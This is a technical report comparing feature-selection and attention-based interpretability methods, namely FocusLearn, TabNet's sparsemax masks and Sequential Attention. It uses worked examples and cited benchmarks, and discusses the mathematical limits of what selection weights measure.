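Training might match hidden states to variables even if the architecture does not, but the loss on the second forecast, $\hat{y}_{\text{att}}$, cannot create that match. If every head reads the same mixed state, swapping the heads for carbon monoxide and rain, along with their $v_i$, leaves $\hat{y}_{\text{att}}$ and its loss unchanged. Only the small networks connect a position to a particular variable, since network $i$ receives $x_i$, and their error affects the scores only if it flows back through the first-layer scaling. The match therefore depends on the same unsettled detail as the training of the weights.

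A user could test the match between scores and variables on a trained network by shuffling the readings of one variable at a time and recording which scores change. If shuffling carbon monoxide changes all fifteen scores about equally, the labels mean little. A poor match would damage the selection, because the cut would keep and remove variables for reasons unrelated to them. The curves would still be valid, because the small network for carbon monoxide receives the carbon monoxide readings themselves, and its curve shows what the deployed model does with them, however the variable was selected.

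### Later work on FocusLearn

Su's thesis extends the 2024 paper with a more detailed account of the mechanism and experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. It also develops the hearing-aid application, which was motivated by SMART BEAR, a European project on health in old age. Clinicians in the project wanted to know what leads patients to use their hearing aids more. The project had not yet collected enough data, so Su used recordings from 98 users of connected hearing aids. These recordings lack some variables of interest, such as user satisfaction.

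Su proposes future work on adding interactions between variables, studying how many small networks to use, evaluating the explanations with subjective and objective measures, and extending the method from time series to language. Adding interactions would change the deployed model the most. Su and colleagues had already raised the possibility that the attention mechanism could create combined features, each feeding a single small network. A curve for such a feature would still be exact, but its horizontal axis would show a mixture of variables, so a reader would need to know how they were combined to learn anything from the curve about carbon monoxide or wind.

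## How TabNet's sparse masks work and how they differ

Unlike FocusLearn, which selects one subset of variables and then discards the network that chose it, TabNet keeps its selecting network and makes a new selection for every case. *TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2021), first circulated in 2019, describes a design for ordinary tables of data, where ensembles of decision trees still dominated. Arık and Pfister wanted a neural network that, like a tree, uses only a few columns for each part of a decision.

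TabNet builds on a small network that imitates a decision tree. In that network, a mask picks out one column, such as carbon monoxide. A linear layer with a bias then places a boundary at some concentration, a ReLU outputs zero on one side of it, and the network adds up the outputs from the remaining regions. TabNet learns its masks from data, puts a deeper network behind each one, and repeats the process over several decision steps.

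### What happens in a decision step

A case is one row of the table, a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of $D$ numbers. TabNet normalises each column and gives the same row to every step. At step $i$, a component called the attentive transformer produces a mask $\mathbf{M}[i]$, which holds one weight for each column. The network multiplies the row by the mask and passes the result to the feature transformer $\mathbf{f}_i$ (not to be confused with the shape functions of an additive model):

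$$[\mathbf{d}[i], \mathbf{a}[i]] = \mathbf{f}_i(\mathbf{M}[i] \odot \mathbf{x}).$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}[i]$ goes towards the prediction, and $\mathbf{a}[i]$ goes to the next attentive transformer, which uses it to compute the next mask. After the last step, TabNet adds up the positive parts of the decision vectors and applies one linear layer:

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{out}} = \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{d}[i]), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{final}}\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{out}}.$$

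Despite their names, neither component is a Transformer of the kind used in language models. In the standard version, the feature transformer has four layers, two shared by all steps and two specific to each step. Each layer is fully connected, normalises its outputs, and then applies a gated linear unit, which multiplies half of the outputs by numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the other half. After the first layer, every number is a mixture of all the columns that the mask let through, much like a component of an LSTM's hidden state.

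The first step has no previous step to supply $\mathbf{a}[0]$, so *tab network*, an implementation in R, computes it from the whole unmasked row. Every column can therefore influence the first mask, including columns that the mask then removes.

### From scores to exact zeros

The attentive transformer computes the mask as

$$\mathbf{M}[i] = \text{sparsemax}\left(\mathbf{P}[i-1] \odot h_i(\mathbf{a}[i-1])\right).$$

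Here $h_i$, a fully connected layer followed by normalisation, gives each column a score, and $\mathbf{P}[i-1]$ corrects that score for the column's earlier use. At the first step, all entries of $\mathbf{P}[i-1]$ are 1.

Sparsemax comes from Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*. Where softmax leaves some weight on every column, sparsemax returns the list of non-negative weights adding up to 1 that lies closest to the scores $\mathbf{z}$:

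$$\text{sparsemax}(\mathbf{z}) = \underset{\mathbf{p}\,\ge\,0,\ \sum_j p_j = 1}{\text{argmin}} \|\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{z}\|^2.$$

The solution subtracts one threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero, with $\tau$ chosen so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose carbon monoxide, wind speed and rain have scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The number of columns that stay is the largest $k$ for which 1 plus $k$ times the $k$-th largest score exceeds the sum of the $k$ largest scores. For $k = 2$, 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, which exceeds 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1. For $k = 3$, 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, which does not exceed 2.2. Two columns therefore stay, and the threshold is $\tau$ = (2.1 − 1)/2 = 0.55.

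| | Carbon monoxide | Wind speed | Rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sparsemax weight | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Softmax weight | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The number of columns kept depends on the scores and doesn't have to be set in advance. With scores of 1.2, 0.1 and 0, carbon monoxide would get all the weight, because when one column's score is at least 1 higher than every other, the rest get zero. FocusLearn's top-$n$ cut would keep the same number of variables in both cases.

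Sparsemax also changes the weights gradually, whereas the top-$n$ cut makes them jump. If the score for rain rises from 0.1 to 0.55, its weight stays at zero, and at 0.56 it is about 0.007. Martins and Astudillo's formula for the derivative is zero for any column outside the surviving set, so a small change in rain's score below the threshold has no effect on the weights. As with the top-$n$ cut, training therefore gets no signal from this case about whether to raise rain's score. TabNet can still learn to use rain, because the same scoring layer serves all cases and rain may pass the threshold in some of them.

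TabNet combines hard selection, which removes some columns, with soft weighting of the rest. The weights at each step add up to 1, so a column's weight depends on the other columns' scores, as it does with softmax.

### Spreading the selection across steps

If every step selected the same columns, the extra steps would add little. Arık and Pfister therefore scale the scores by how much earlier steps have used each column:

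$$\mathbf{P}[i] = \prod_{j=1}^{i}\left(\gamma - \mathbf{M}[j]\right).$$

$\mathbf{P}$ is the prior scale and $\gamma$ is the relaxation parameter. With $\gamma = 1.5$, the mask of 0.65, 0.35 and 0 gives a prior scale of 0.85 for carbon monoxide, 1.15 for wind speed and 1.5 for rain. If the scoring layer of the second step produced the same raw scores as before, the scaled scores would be 1.02, 1.035 and 0.15. Sparsemax would turn these into weights of 0.49, 0.51 and 0, so wind speed would slightly outweigh carbon monoxide.

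If the raw scores stayed the same at every step, the factor for rain would grow by half each time: 1.5, 2.25, 3.4, 5.1, 7.6. At the sixth step rain would pass the threshold and get a weight of 0.15, although nothing about the case had changed. A weight in a later mask therefore partly reflects which columns the earlier masks left out. Real scores do change between steps, and many models have too few steps for a column to pass the threshold this way (DreamQuark's *pytorch_tabnet package*, a widely used implementation, defaults to three steps and $\gamma = 1.3$).

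Setting $\gamma = 1$ in Arık and Pfister's formula does not guarantee that the network uses a feature at only one step, although they write that it does. With $\gamma = 1$, the prior scale after the first mask is 0.35, 0.65 and 1, and the same raw scores then give weights of about 0.39, 0.55 and 0.07, so carbon monoxide is still in use. Only a column that receives the full weight of 1 has its later scores set to zero, and even a score of zero can get the largest weight if the others are negative.

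Negative scores also reverse the effect of the prior scale. If carbon monoxide and rain both have a raw score of −0.4 at the second step, their scaled scores are −0.34 and −0.6, so carbon monoxide has the higher score even though it has already been used. Negative scores are probably common, because the normalisation in $h_i$ centres each column's scores around zero before a learned shift. The prior scale is better understood as encouraging variety than as preventing reuse.

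A penalty in the training loss controls how concentrated the masks are. For $B$ cases and $N$ steps it is the average entropy of the masks,

$$L_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{1}{N B}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{D} -M_{b,j}[i]\,\log\left(M_{b,j}[i] + \epsilon\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. A mask with all its weight on one column has an entropy of 0. The mask of 0.65, 0.35 and 0 has an entropy of 0.65, and three equal weights give 1.10. Training adds this penalty to the prediction error after multiplying it by a coefficient $\lambda_{\text{sparse}}$.

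Arık and Pfister choose both $\gamma$ and $\lambda_{\text{sparse}}$ by accuracy on validation data. On a task of classifying forest types from map data, their base model reached 96.99%. Removing the entropy penalty lowered accuracy by 0.49 percentage points, and raising its coefficient a hundredfold lowered it by 3.12. Changing $\gamma$ from 1.5 to 1.0 lowered accuracy by 0.32 points, and changing it to 3.0 lowered it by 0.50. Accuracy is therefore only a weak guide for choosing $\gamma$, which directly affects how the steps share out the columns. When few weights are nonzero, the penalty may be as much the reason as the data.

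### The aggregate mask

A TabNet with five steps produces five masks for each case. To get one set of weights, Arık and Pfister give each step a coefficient, the sum of the positive entries in its decision vector:

$$\eta_b[i] = \sum_{c} \text{ReLU}\left(d_{b,c}[i]\right).$$

They then average the masks with these coefficients and rescale the result so that it adds up to 1 for each case $b$:

$$M_{\text{agg-}b,j} = \frac{\sum_i \eta_b[i]\,M_{b,j}[i]}{\sum_{j}\sum_i \eta_b[i]\,M_{b,j}[i]}.$$

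If the two masks from the example, (0.65, 0.35, 0) and (0.49, 0.51, 0), have coefficients of 3 and 1, the aggregate weights are 0.61 for carbon monoxide, 0.39 for wind speed and 0 for rain.

Arık and Pfister write that a single mask value "would correspond to the feature importance" of an input if $\mathbf{f}_i$ "were a linear function". In TabNet, $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a stack of gated layers, so it is not linear. They justify the aggregate by noting that the steps' outputs combine linearly at the end, but they introduce its coefficients with the words "We simply propose" and offer no proof that the result measures a feature's effect.

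Even if the step after the mask were linear, a feature's mask weight would not necessarily equal its effect on the output. If a linear step multiplies column $j$ by its mask weight $M_j$ and then by a learned coefficient $w_j$, one extra unit of $x_j$ changes the output by $w_j M_j$. Suppose carbon monoxide has a mask weight of 0.65 and a coefficient of 0.1, while wind speed has a mask weight of 0.35 and a coefficient of 10. The effects are 0.065 and 3.5, so wind speed has over fifty times the effect per unit despite its smaller mask weight. Mask weights equal the effects only if all the coefficients are 1, and are proportional to the effects only if the coefficients are all equal.

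The mask's weights also don't include the value of the reading. If a carbon monoxide reading is exactly average and its normalised value is 0, the feature transformer receives 0 whether the weight is 0.65 or 0.05. That 0 alone could mean either that the mask removed the column or that the reading was average.

The step coefficients have a separate weakness, because $\eta$ leaves out the final linear layer. Suppose the first step's decision vector is (3, 0), the second's is (0, 1), and $W_{\text{final}}$ is (0, 5). The first step then adds nothing to the prediction and the second adds 5. Yet their coefficients are 3 and 1, so the first step's mask gets three quarters of the aggregate weight. A trained network may be far from this extreme, but the training loss doesn't rule it out. The aggregate mask is therefore a reasonable guess at feature importance that needs testing on each model.

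Arık and Pfister's results on real data fit this reading. On a data set of mushrooms, TabNet gave odour 43% of the aggregate weight, while three other explanation methods gave it less than 30%. Odour alone is enough to classify over 98.5% of these mushrooms correctly, but this does not make 43% the better figure, because a share of mask weight has no fixed relation to accuracy. On US census data used to predict income, TabNet and three other methods all ranked age first. They disagreed about marital status, which TabNet ranked ninth and SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, ranked second. The other methods' rankings do not describe the same trained network, so comparing them with TabNet's does not settle whether its masks are faithful.

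### Time as extra columns

TabNet processes one row at a time, and that row is its only information about the past. To forecast Beijing's PM2.5 from the past day, a modeller has to lay out 24 hours of 12 variables as 288 columns, perhaps with extra columns for the hour and month. TabNet also has no information that lag 3 lies between lags 2 and 4. Reordering the 288 columns in the same way for every row would leave it with an equivalent learning problem, because its layers don't use column order.

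The masks then contain one weight for each lag, which is more detail than most users want. Summing the 24 weights for carbon monoxide gives a figure for the whole series, but that figure has every weakness of the individual weights. Users can instead group the columns beforehand, since DreamQuark's package can apply attention to groups. One mask weight would then cover all 24 readings of carbon monoxide, but it would not show which hours mattered.

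Arık and Pfister tested TabNet on one forecasting task of this sort, predicting sales at Rossmann stores. They trained on data from 2014, tested on data from 2015, and represented time with columns such as the day. TabNet had a mean squared error of 485.12, slightly below the 489.75 of CatBoost, the best of the tree ensembles. The time columns had high importance, and Arık and Pfister saw a benefit from per-example selection on holidays, when sales follow different patterns. This is good evidence that the layout can work for forecasting, but TabNet's lead is too small to show much about which model is better.

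FocusLearn's LSTM reads the hours in order, but only to choose the inputs. In use, FocusLearn depends on lags supplied as separate inputs, as TabNet does.

### Recurrent selection and sparse masks side by side

| | TabNet | FocusLearn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the weights | Columns that the previous step selected and processed; at the first step, the whole row | Hidden states of an LSTM that reads the series |
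| From scores to selection | Sparsemax; the number of survivors varies | Softmax, then a cut that keeps the $n$ largest |
| Scope | Per example, with a new mask at every step | Global: one subset for all cases, going by Su's description |
| Mask in the deployed model | Runs for every prediction | Does not run; only the chosen subset remains |
| After selection | The network mixes the selected columns nonlinearly | Each variable has its own small network, and the model adds the outputs |
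| How time enters | As columns | Through the LSTM during training; as separate inputs in use |
| Meaning of a zero | The column's value does not enter this step for this case, but may enter others or influence the masks | Softmax gives no zeros; a zero in the binary mask removes the variable from every forecast |

If FocusLearn drops rain, people can use the model without measuring rain. A zero for rain in TabNet's mask applies only to one step for one case, so the model may still use rain at the next step or in another case. Even if rain has a zero at every step for a case, TabNet needs the reading to compute the masks. Users therefore still have to measure rain unless someone retrains the model without it.

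Unlike FocusLearn's attention weights, TabNet's masks are part of the computation that produces the prediction, which is a clear advantage. A user can read from them exactly which columns entered the feature transformer for one patient or one hour, but can only guess whether those columns mattered. Because TabNet mixes the selected columns, it can also represent interactions that an additive model cannot represent without a specially built input, such as a north wind that clears the air only when it blows hard.

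FocusLearn's strength is that it shows how a feature's values affect the prediction. In the model that Su and colleagues trained to predict rain in Australia, the curve for humidity shows that readings from 60 to 99% at 3 p.m. push the prediction towards rain the next day. The curve for wind direction shows a higher chance of rain with a northerly wind than with a more southerly one. A mask weight of 0.4 on humidity would not show whether humid afternoons made the model predict rain or sunshine. Su and colleagues similarly object that TabNet's explanations only attribute importance to features.

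A user can also describe a single case with FocusLearn by reading the curves at that day's values. The curves are the better tool for questions such as "how does carbon monoxide affect the forecast?", provided that an additive model predicts well enough. When the relevant inputs change from case to case, a global subset has to include all of them, and a per-example mask may give a shorter and more useful list.

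Su and colleagues compared FocusLearn with an LSTM, the tree ensemble XGBoost and two additive models, but not with TabNet. They therefore did not test this trade-off directly, and their results do not show which of the two selectors forecasts better on the same series.

### Where TabNet-type models stand

Later work has overtaken TabNet on accuracy. *Attention Versus Contrastive Learning of Tabular Data* (Rabbani, Medri and Samad, 2024) reviews several newer networks whose developers reported better results than TabNet's. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 methods on 300 data sets, with 100 tuning trials for each. It groups TabNet with networks modelled on trees, which often overfit in its tests. On two-class problems, how TabNet compared with a plain, well-tuned network varied widely between data sets.

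By 2026 the leading methods were tabular foundation models. These are networks trained in advance, usually on large numbers of synthetic tables, that predict on a new table by reading its labelled rows, with no further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that scores 1,676 on the TabArena benchmark, where a default random forest scores 1,000, but ranks only 11th of 99 entries. TabNet is not among the methods that *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists for the same benchmark, or among the 23 models that *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) tested on 94 biomedical data sets. Foundation models were the strongest family in *TabBioMed*, but the ten best models, which included tree ensembles and ordinary neural networks, did not differ significantly. *TabBioMed* left out tasks that need a model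 of time, so its ranking is only indirect evidence about forecasting.

Researchers still choose TabNet for its masks. *Prostate-VarBench* (2025) applies it to genetic variants in prostate cancer, using 56 input features in eight clinical groups, and sums the masks for each case by feature and by group. *One scale to rule them all* (2026) uses it to predict how many cells survive irradiation and describes its interpretability as intrinsic. *XNNTab* (2025) discusses InterpreTabNet, a variant in which a language model interprets the masks, and classes its explanations as post-hoc because the network does not predict directly from interpretable features. The post-hoc label fits the aggregate mask, which TabNet computes alongside the prediction but does not use to make it. The individual masks do take part in the prediction, but the later processing of the inputs is as opaque as in any other deep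 network.

Researchers have also continued to read attention weights as importance since TabNet lost its lead in accuracy. *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models* (Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues, 2024) presents sTabNet, which has a different design from TabNet despite its name. It gets its sparsity by grouping similar features and connecting each group to its own neuron, and an added attention layer gives every feature a weight. To check these weights, Raieli and colleagues removed features and found that accuracy dropped sharply without the highly weighted ones. This supports using the weights to find useful features, but it does not establish that a feature with twice the weight has twice the effect.

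## Mathematical results on what selection weights measure

The clearest mathematical results on selection weights concern linear regression, which is much simpler than a recurrent network. They identify conditions that must hold for a weight to measure anything, and FocusLearn and TabNet mostly do not meet them.

### Why a weight needs a constraint

Suppose a linear model multiplies a reading $x$ by a weight $w$ and then by a coefficient $\theta$. The reading contributes $w\theta x$ to the forecast, so only the product $\beta = w\theta$ matters, as with FocusLearn's first-layer scaling. A product of 4 can come from $w = 2$ and $\theta = 2$ or from $w = 1$ and $\theta = 4$, so $w$ alone has no fixed meaning. *SAND* (Pad, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same is true of any network that multiplies its inputs by freely trained weights, because its first layer can absorb the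 weights.

A penalty on the size of both numbers removes the ambiguity. Weight decay, a routine addition to the training loss, adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w^2 + \theta^2)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. With $\lambda = 1$, the choice $w = \theta = 2$ costs (4 + 4)/2 = 4, while $w = 1$ and $\theta = 4$ costs (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5. An equal split is the cheapest way to reach any product, because $(|w| - |\theta|)^2$ cannot be negative, and therefore

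$$\frac{w^2 + \theta^2}{2} \;\ge\; |w\theta| = |\beta|.$$

The two sides are equal only when $|w| = |\theta|$. Once training has found the best split, the penalty equals $\lambda|\beta|$, the penalty used by the lasso, a standard method for fitting regressions that use few variables. *Sequential Attention for Feature Selection* (Yasuda, Bateni and colleagues, 2022) builds on this equivalence and credits the argument to Hoff (2017).

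The lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so even a slightly useful variable gets a small coefficient. The lasso penalty has the same slope right up to zero, so a variable stays at zero unless it reduces the error faster than the penalty grows. Multiplying each variable's coefficient by a weight and putting a squared penalty on both therefore amounts to hard selection, although a squared penalty on either one alone would not remove variables.

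In this setting, the size of a weight is $\sqrt{|\beta|}$. Ranking variables by weight therefore gives the same order as ranking them by coefficient size, but the proportions differ. Weights of 0.5 and 0.1 correspond to coefficients of size 0.25 and 0.01, a ratio of 25 rather than 5. The coefficients also depend on units. If wind speed is recorded in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second, the coefficient that gives the same forecasts is 3.6 times smaller. A ranking by weight makes sense only if the inputs are on the same scale, and Yasuda and colleagues assume that they are.

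Without a penalty, the final values of $w$ and $\theta$ depend on their starting values. A very small step of gradient descent changes $w^2$ and $\theta^2$ by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. If $w$ starts at 1 and $\theta$ at 0, training reaches the product 4 at about $w = 2.13$ and $\theta = 1.88$. If $w$ starts at 0 and $\theta$ at 3, it reaches the same product at about $w = 1.23$ and $\theta = 3.24$. Both runs give the same forecasts, but $w$ is about 1.7 times as large in the first.

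Pad and colleagues use noise as the constraint instead. Their layer replaces each input with

$$\tilde{x}_i = a_i x_i + (1 - a_i) z_i, \qquad \sum_i a_i^2 = k,$$

where $a_i$ is a trainable gain, $z_i$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $k$ is the number of variables to keep. A later layer can double an input that has a gain of 0.5, but it doubles the noise as well. In linear regression the noise adds $\sigma^2\sum_i \beta_i^2(1/a_i - 1)^2$ to the loss. A variable with a gain of 1 adds nothing, one with a gain of 0.5 adds $\sigma^2\beta_i^2$, and one with a gain of 0.1 adds 81 times as much. Training then tends to push $k$ of the gains towards 1 and the rest towards 0. The finished gains say which variables the network kept, but since the kept ones all have gains near 1, they hardly rank them.

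### Sequential Attention

Yasuda and colleagues, at Google Research and Carnegie Mellon University, presented Sequential Attention at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023. It picks variables one at a time. Let $S$ be the set of variables selected so far, which starts out empty. In each round the method multiplies variable $i$ by

$$s_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \in S, \\ \dfrac{\exp(w_i)}{\sum_{j \notin S}\exp(w_j)} & \text{if } i \notin S, \end{cases}$$

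and trains the numbers $w_i$ together with the network. It then adds the unselected variable with the largest $w_i$ to $S$ and starts the next round. After $k$ rounds it stops. The weights don't depend on the case, so unlike AFS the method needs no averaging to arrive at one global subset.

Sequential Attention is a version of greedy forward selection that requires training far fewer models. Greedy forward selection trains a separate model for every candidate in every round, so choosing ten of the 288 lagged Beijing inputs would take 2,835 models. Sequential Attention needs ten, and in practice Yasuda and colleagues train only one, by dividing the training time into $k$ phases. They found it important to reset the attention weights after each phase, while the network's other weights could carry over. With many candidates, the softmax makes every weight tiny, which slows training unless the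 modeller raises the learning rate or makes the softmax sharper.

When selection ends, every selected variable has a weight of exactly 1, so the final mask doesn't rank them. A user who wants a ranking has to use the order in which the variables were selected or the weights from each round.

### The equivalence with orthogonal matching pursuit

The main theorem covers a modified version of the method. Yasuda and colleagues drop the softmax, multiply each unselected variable by $w_i$ itself, penalise the squares of the unselected variables' weights and coefficients, and fit a linear regression by least squares. They prove that this version is equivalent to orthogonal matching pursuit, or OMP, an algorithm from 1993. OMP fits a regression on the variables selected so far, computes the errors that remain, and adds the variable most strongly correlated with those errors:

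$$i^* = \underset{i \notin S}{\text{argmax}}\;\left|\mathbf{X}_i^\top(\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{X}_S\boldsymbol{\beta}_S)\right|.$$

Here $\mathbf{X}_i$ is the column of readings for variable $i$, scaled to length 1. The vector $\mathbf{y}$ contains the target values, and $\boldsymbol{\beta}_S$ contains the fitted coefficients.

The proof has two steps. First, the weights and penalties amount to a lasso penalty on only the unselected variables, by the argument above, so the method becomes an existing algorithm called Sequential LASSO. The second step is to show that the first variable to enter as the penalty weakens is the one OMP would choose. Under a strong enough penalty, every unselected coefficient is zero, and the errors are those of a plain regression on $S$. A coefficient can only become nonzero when its variable's correlation with the errors exceeds a threshold set by the penalty. As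 the penalty weakens, the threshold falls, and the variable with the largest correlation exceeds it first. OMP would choose the same variable. Yasuda and colleagues prove this geometrically, by projecting the errors onto the region where no correlation exceeds the threshold. The two algorithms can differ only in how they break ties.

The step needs no assumption about how the data arose, and the method inherits OMP's guarantee that its error is at most a certain multiple of the smallest achievable error. That multiple grows, and the guarantee weakens, as small groups of columns come closer to repeating one another. The usual measure of this overlap is the condition number, which for a pair of columns is 3 at a correlation of 0.5 and 39 at 0.95.

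So in this one setting there is an exact answer to what the winning weight measures: how strongly a variable correlates with the errors that the selected variables leave. This is close to the variable's marginal gain, the amount by which adding it would reduce the squared error, but not the same. The exact gain is

$$\frac{\left(\mathbf{X}_i^\top\mathbf{r}\right)^2}{\left\|\mathbf{X}_i^{\perp}\right\|^2},$$

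where $\mathbf{r}$ is the vector of remaining errors and $\mathbf{X}_i^{\perp}$ is the part of the column that the selected variables cannot reproduce. If they reproduce 90% of the column's squared length, the gain is ten times the squared correlation, and OMP underrates the variable. Neither quantity says how far the forecast moves when the input changes.

### Benchmarks and the role of the softmax

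Yasuda and colleagues tested the original version, with the softmax, by selecting 50 features for a network with one hidden layer. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on six standard data sets. "One-round attention" is an earlier method by Liao and colleagues, and the last column is for an adaptation of OMP to neural networks.

| Data set | Sequential Attention | One-round attention | Sequential LASSO | Adapted OMP |
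| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mice Protein | 99.3 | 98.1 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| MNIST (digits) | 95.6 | 94.4 | 95.9 | 91.2 |
| MNIST-Fashion | 85.4 | 84.3 | 85.4 | 82.9 |
| ISOLET (speech) | 92.0 | 86.6 | 92.0 | 72.7 |
| COIL-20 (images) | 99.7 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 96.7 |
| Activity (sensors) | 93.1 | 89.7 | 93.1 | 90.5 |

Sequential Attention does well here, and Sequential LASSO nearly matches it, as the theory suggests. The last column is surprising because OMP and the modified Sequential Attention are the same algorithm in linear regression, but their network versions are 19 points apart on ISOLET. Yasuda and colleagues conclude that OMP does not carry over well to deep networks. The theorem therefore can't fully explain why Sequential Attention works on deep networks.

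They also ran it on Criteo, a set of over three billion advertising records with 39 features, and write that it outperforms the other methods from 15 features upwards. In their results, it does so at 15, 20 and 25 features, but a version of the lasso is level or very slightly ahead at 30 and 35, and clearly better at 5 and 10.

Pad and colleagues later tested Sequential Attention on nine data sets, and it again ranked at or near the top on most of them. It did worse on HAR70, a data set for recognising physical activities, where they added 100 columns of noise to six informative inputs. Each method selected six inputs in each of ten runs. Sequential Attention missed one informative input in eight of the runs, and ten of its 60 selections were noise. The one-round attention method made no mistakes. Accuracy was 90.1% with Sequential Attention and 91.0% with the one-round method, so someone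 who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to suspect that some of the selected inputs were noise.

In another experiment, Yasuda and colleagues replaced the softmax with $|w_i|$, with $w_i^2$, and with versions of both that add up to 1, and performance was nearly identical. They take this to support their conjecture that multiplying by a trainable weight accounts for most of the method's performance and the softmax for very little. However, similar accuracy does not mean that the variants chose the same variables, which matters when the selection is used to explain a model.

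### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers least-squares linear regression with a penalty and no softmax, but the algorithm that Yasuda and colleagues run on networks has a softmax, and its stated objective has no penalty. That objective does not determine the weights, because the first layer can compensate for changes in them, so which variable is selected depends on how training reaches a solution. They show that, in linear regression, combining the softmax with the penalty amounts to a different penalty on the coefficients. Their plots suggest that this penalty also favours solutions with few variables. They leave open whether the guarantees extend to other models and what the softmax contributes.

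In a more recent account from Google, *Sequential Attention*, Fu and Axiotis (2026) describe the algorithm as equivalent to OMP for "a simple linear regression model", without mentioning the missing softmax or the added penalty. They also write that attention scores let researchers see "exactly which parts of the input a model prioritized". The theorem doesn't support that, because it concerns which variable to add next, not how a finished model reaches a decision. Fu and Axiotis are more careful about deep learning, where they list rigorous guarantees as a goal of ongoing work.

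This gives no basis for assuming that a similar result holds for recurrent networks. The proof requires a linear model in which each weight multiplies its own variable, and a new round after each variable is selected. FocusLearn computes its weights from hidden states that mix the variables, and it selects variables in a single step.

Some methods for more complex models have guarantees, but these are based on quantities other than attention weights. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves selection consistency: with enough data, the method picks the right features with high probability. The number of cases it requires grows with the square of the number of features, and the proof uses averages computed from the inputs and the target. *DeepLINK-T* (2024) is closer to the subject of this report because it selects variables in time series,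 using LSTMs. One LSTM network generates a "knockoff" of each series, an artificial series that imitates the original's dependence over time, and another is trained to predict from the originals and knockoffs together. Comparing each original with its knockoff lets the method control the expected share of false selections. A practitioner who needs an error rate for a list of variables would do better with this approach than with attention weights, provided that the model used to generate the knockoffs fits the data reasonably well.

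### Redundant variables

Suppose a city has a carbon monoxide sensor, a second one nearby whose readings correlate with the first at 0.95, and a wind gauge whose readings are independent of both. All three series have a variance of 1, and the PM2.5 level, measured from its average, is the first sensor's reading minus 0.6 times the wind speed. The modeller wants to select two of the three variables and scores each by the size of its covariance with the part of PM2.5 that is still unexplained.

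| | First CO sensor | Second CO sensor | Wind speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score at the start | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Score once the first sensor is in | selected | 0 | 0.60 |

Selecting the two highest-scoring variables at once keeps both sensors and leaves 26% of the variance in PM2.5 unexplained. Selecting one variable at a time keeps the first sensor and the wind gauge, which together explain all the variance. Yasuda and colleagues argue that earlier attention methods can ignore what a variable adds to those already selected.

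A single round of selection can avoid this failure. The lasso, run once on the same data, would also keep the first sensor and the wind gauge, because it fits its coefficients together. To avoid the failure, a method must lower the second sensor's score when the first is already in use. Nobody has shown that FocusLearn does this, so its top ten may contain near copies.

Choosing series one at a time also has a weakness. Suppose pollution is the sum of two independent sources, and a third series is almost exactly their average. The greedy method selects the third series first because it explains about 98% of the variance. If the method can select only two series, it then has room for just one of the sources, although the two sources together would explain all the variance. The forecast is only slightly less accurate, but the selection contains the average and one source instead of both sources.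 In Guyon and Elisseeff's example, where each class occupies two opposite corners of a square, neither coordinate correlates with the class, so OMP has no basis for selecting either.

Even a properly constrained weight loses its meaning when two sensors are exact copies. Suppose the two sensors need a combined coefficient of 4. One sensor can carry all of it, which gives weights of 2 and 0, or each can carry 2, which gives weights of 1.41 and 1.41. Both solutions fit equally well and have the same lasso penalty of 4.

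Gui and colleagues argue that AFS gives redundant features low weights because the short vector $E$ loses some information about them, so the small networks for those features receive too little information. They concede that which redundant features are removed is a separate question, and the mechanism gives no rule for choosing between two copies. The argument is also incomplete, since each small network has trainable constants and could produce a high weight from an uninformative vector.

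*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) turns the problem into a theorem, checked with the proof assistant Lean. If two good models score a pair of variables in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Faithful here means only that the ranking follows the importance scores of the model at hand. Stable means that one ranking serves every model the training procedure might produce, and complete means that there are no ties. The proof takes a few lines. A complete ranking must put one of the pair first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it contradicts the scores of one of them.

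The difficulty is in establishing the premise that such a pair of models exists. The premise is very plausible for interchangeable variables, because swapping them in one model gives another that is equally good. The lasso is an extreme case that fits the premise, since it may keep one variable from a correlated group and give the rest zero weight. For neural networks, Caraker and colleagues state that the result holds if training makes one variable in each group dominant and any variable in the group can become the dominant one. In the example, the second sensor is a noisier version of the first, so a well-trained model might always give the first more weight, and then the theorem would not apply.

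The same reasoning applies to a list of selected variables that keeps one such copy and drops the other, since the list has in effect ranked them. This matters for time series laid out as lags, because a carbon monoxide reading from three hours ago is usually a near copy of the one from four hours ago. Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness and reporting such variables as tied. How often rankings change between training runs is an empirical question.

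### DAG-faithfulness

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues against giving each input a single score, because a time series model works with relations among variables. For example, yesterday's pollution may affect the forecast directly, or only through its effect on today's pollution. A single score per input cannot show which other variables a dependency runs through.

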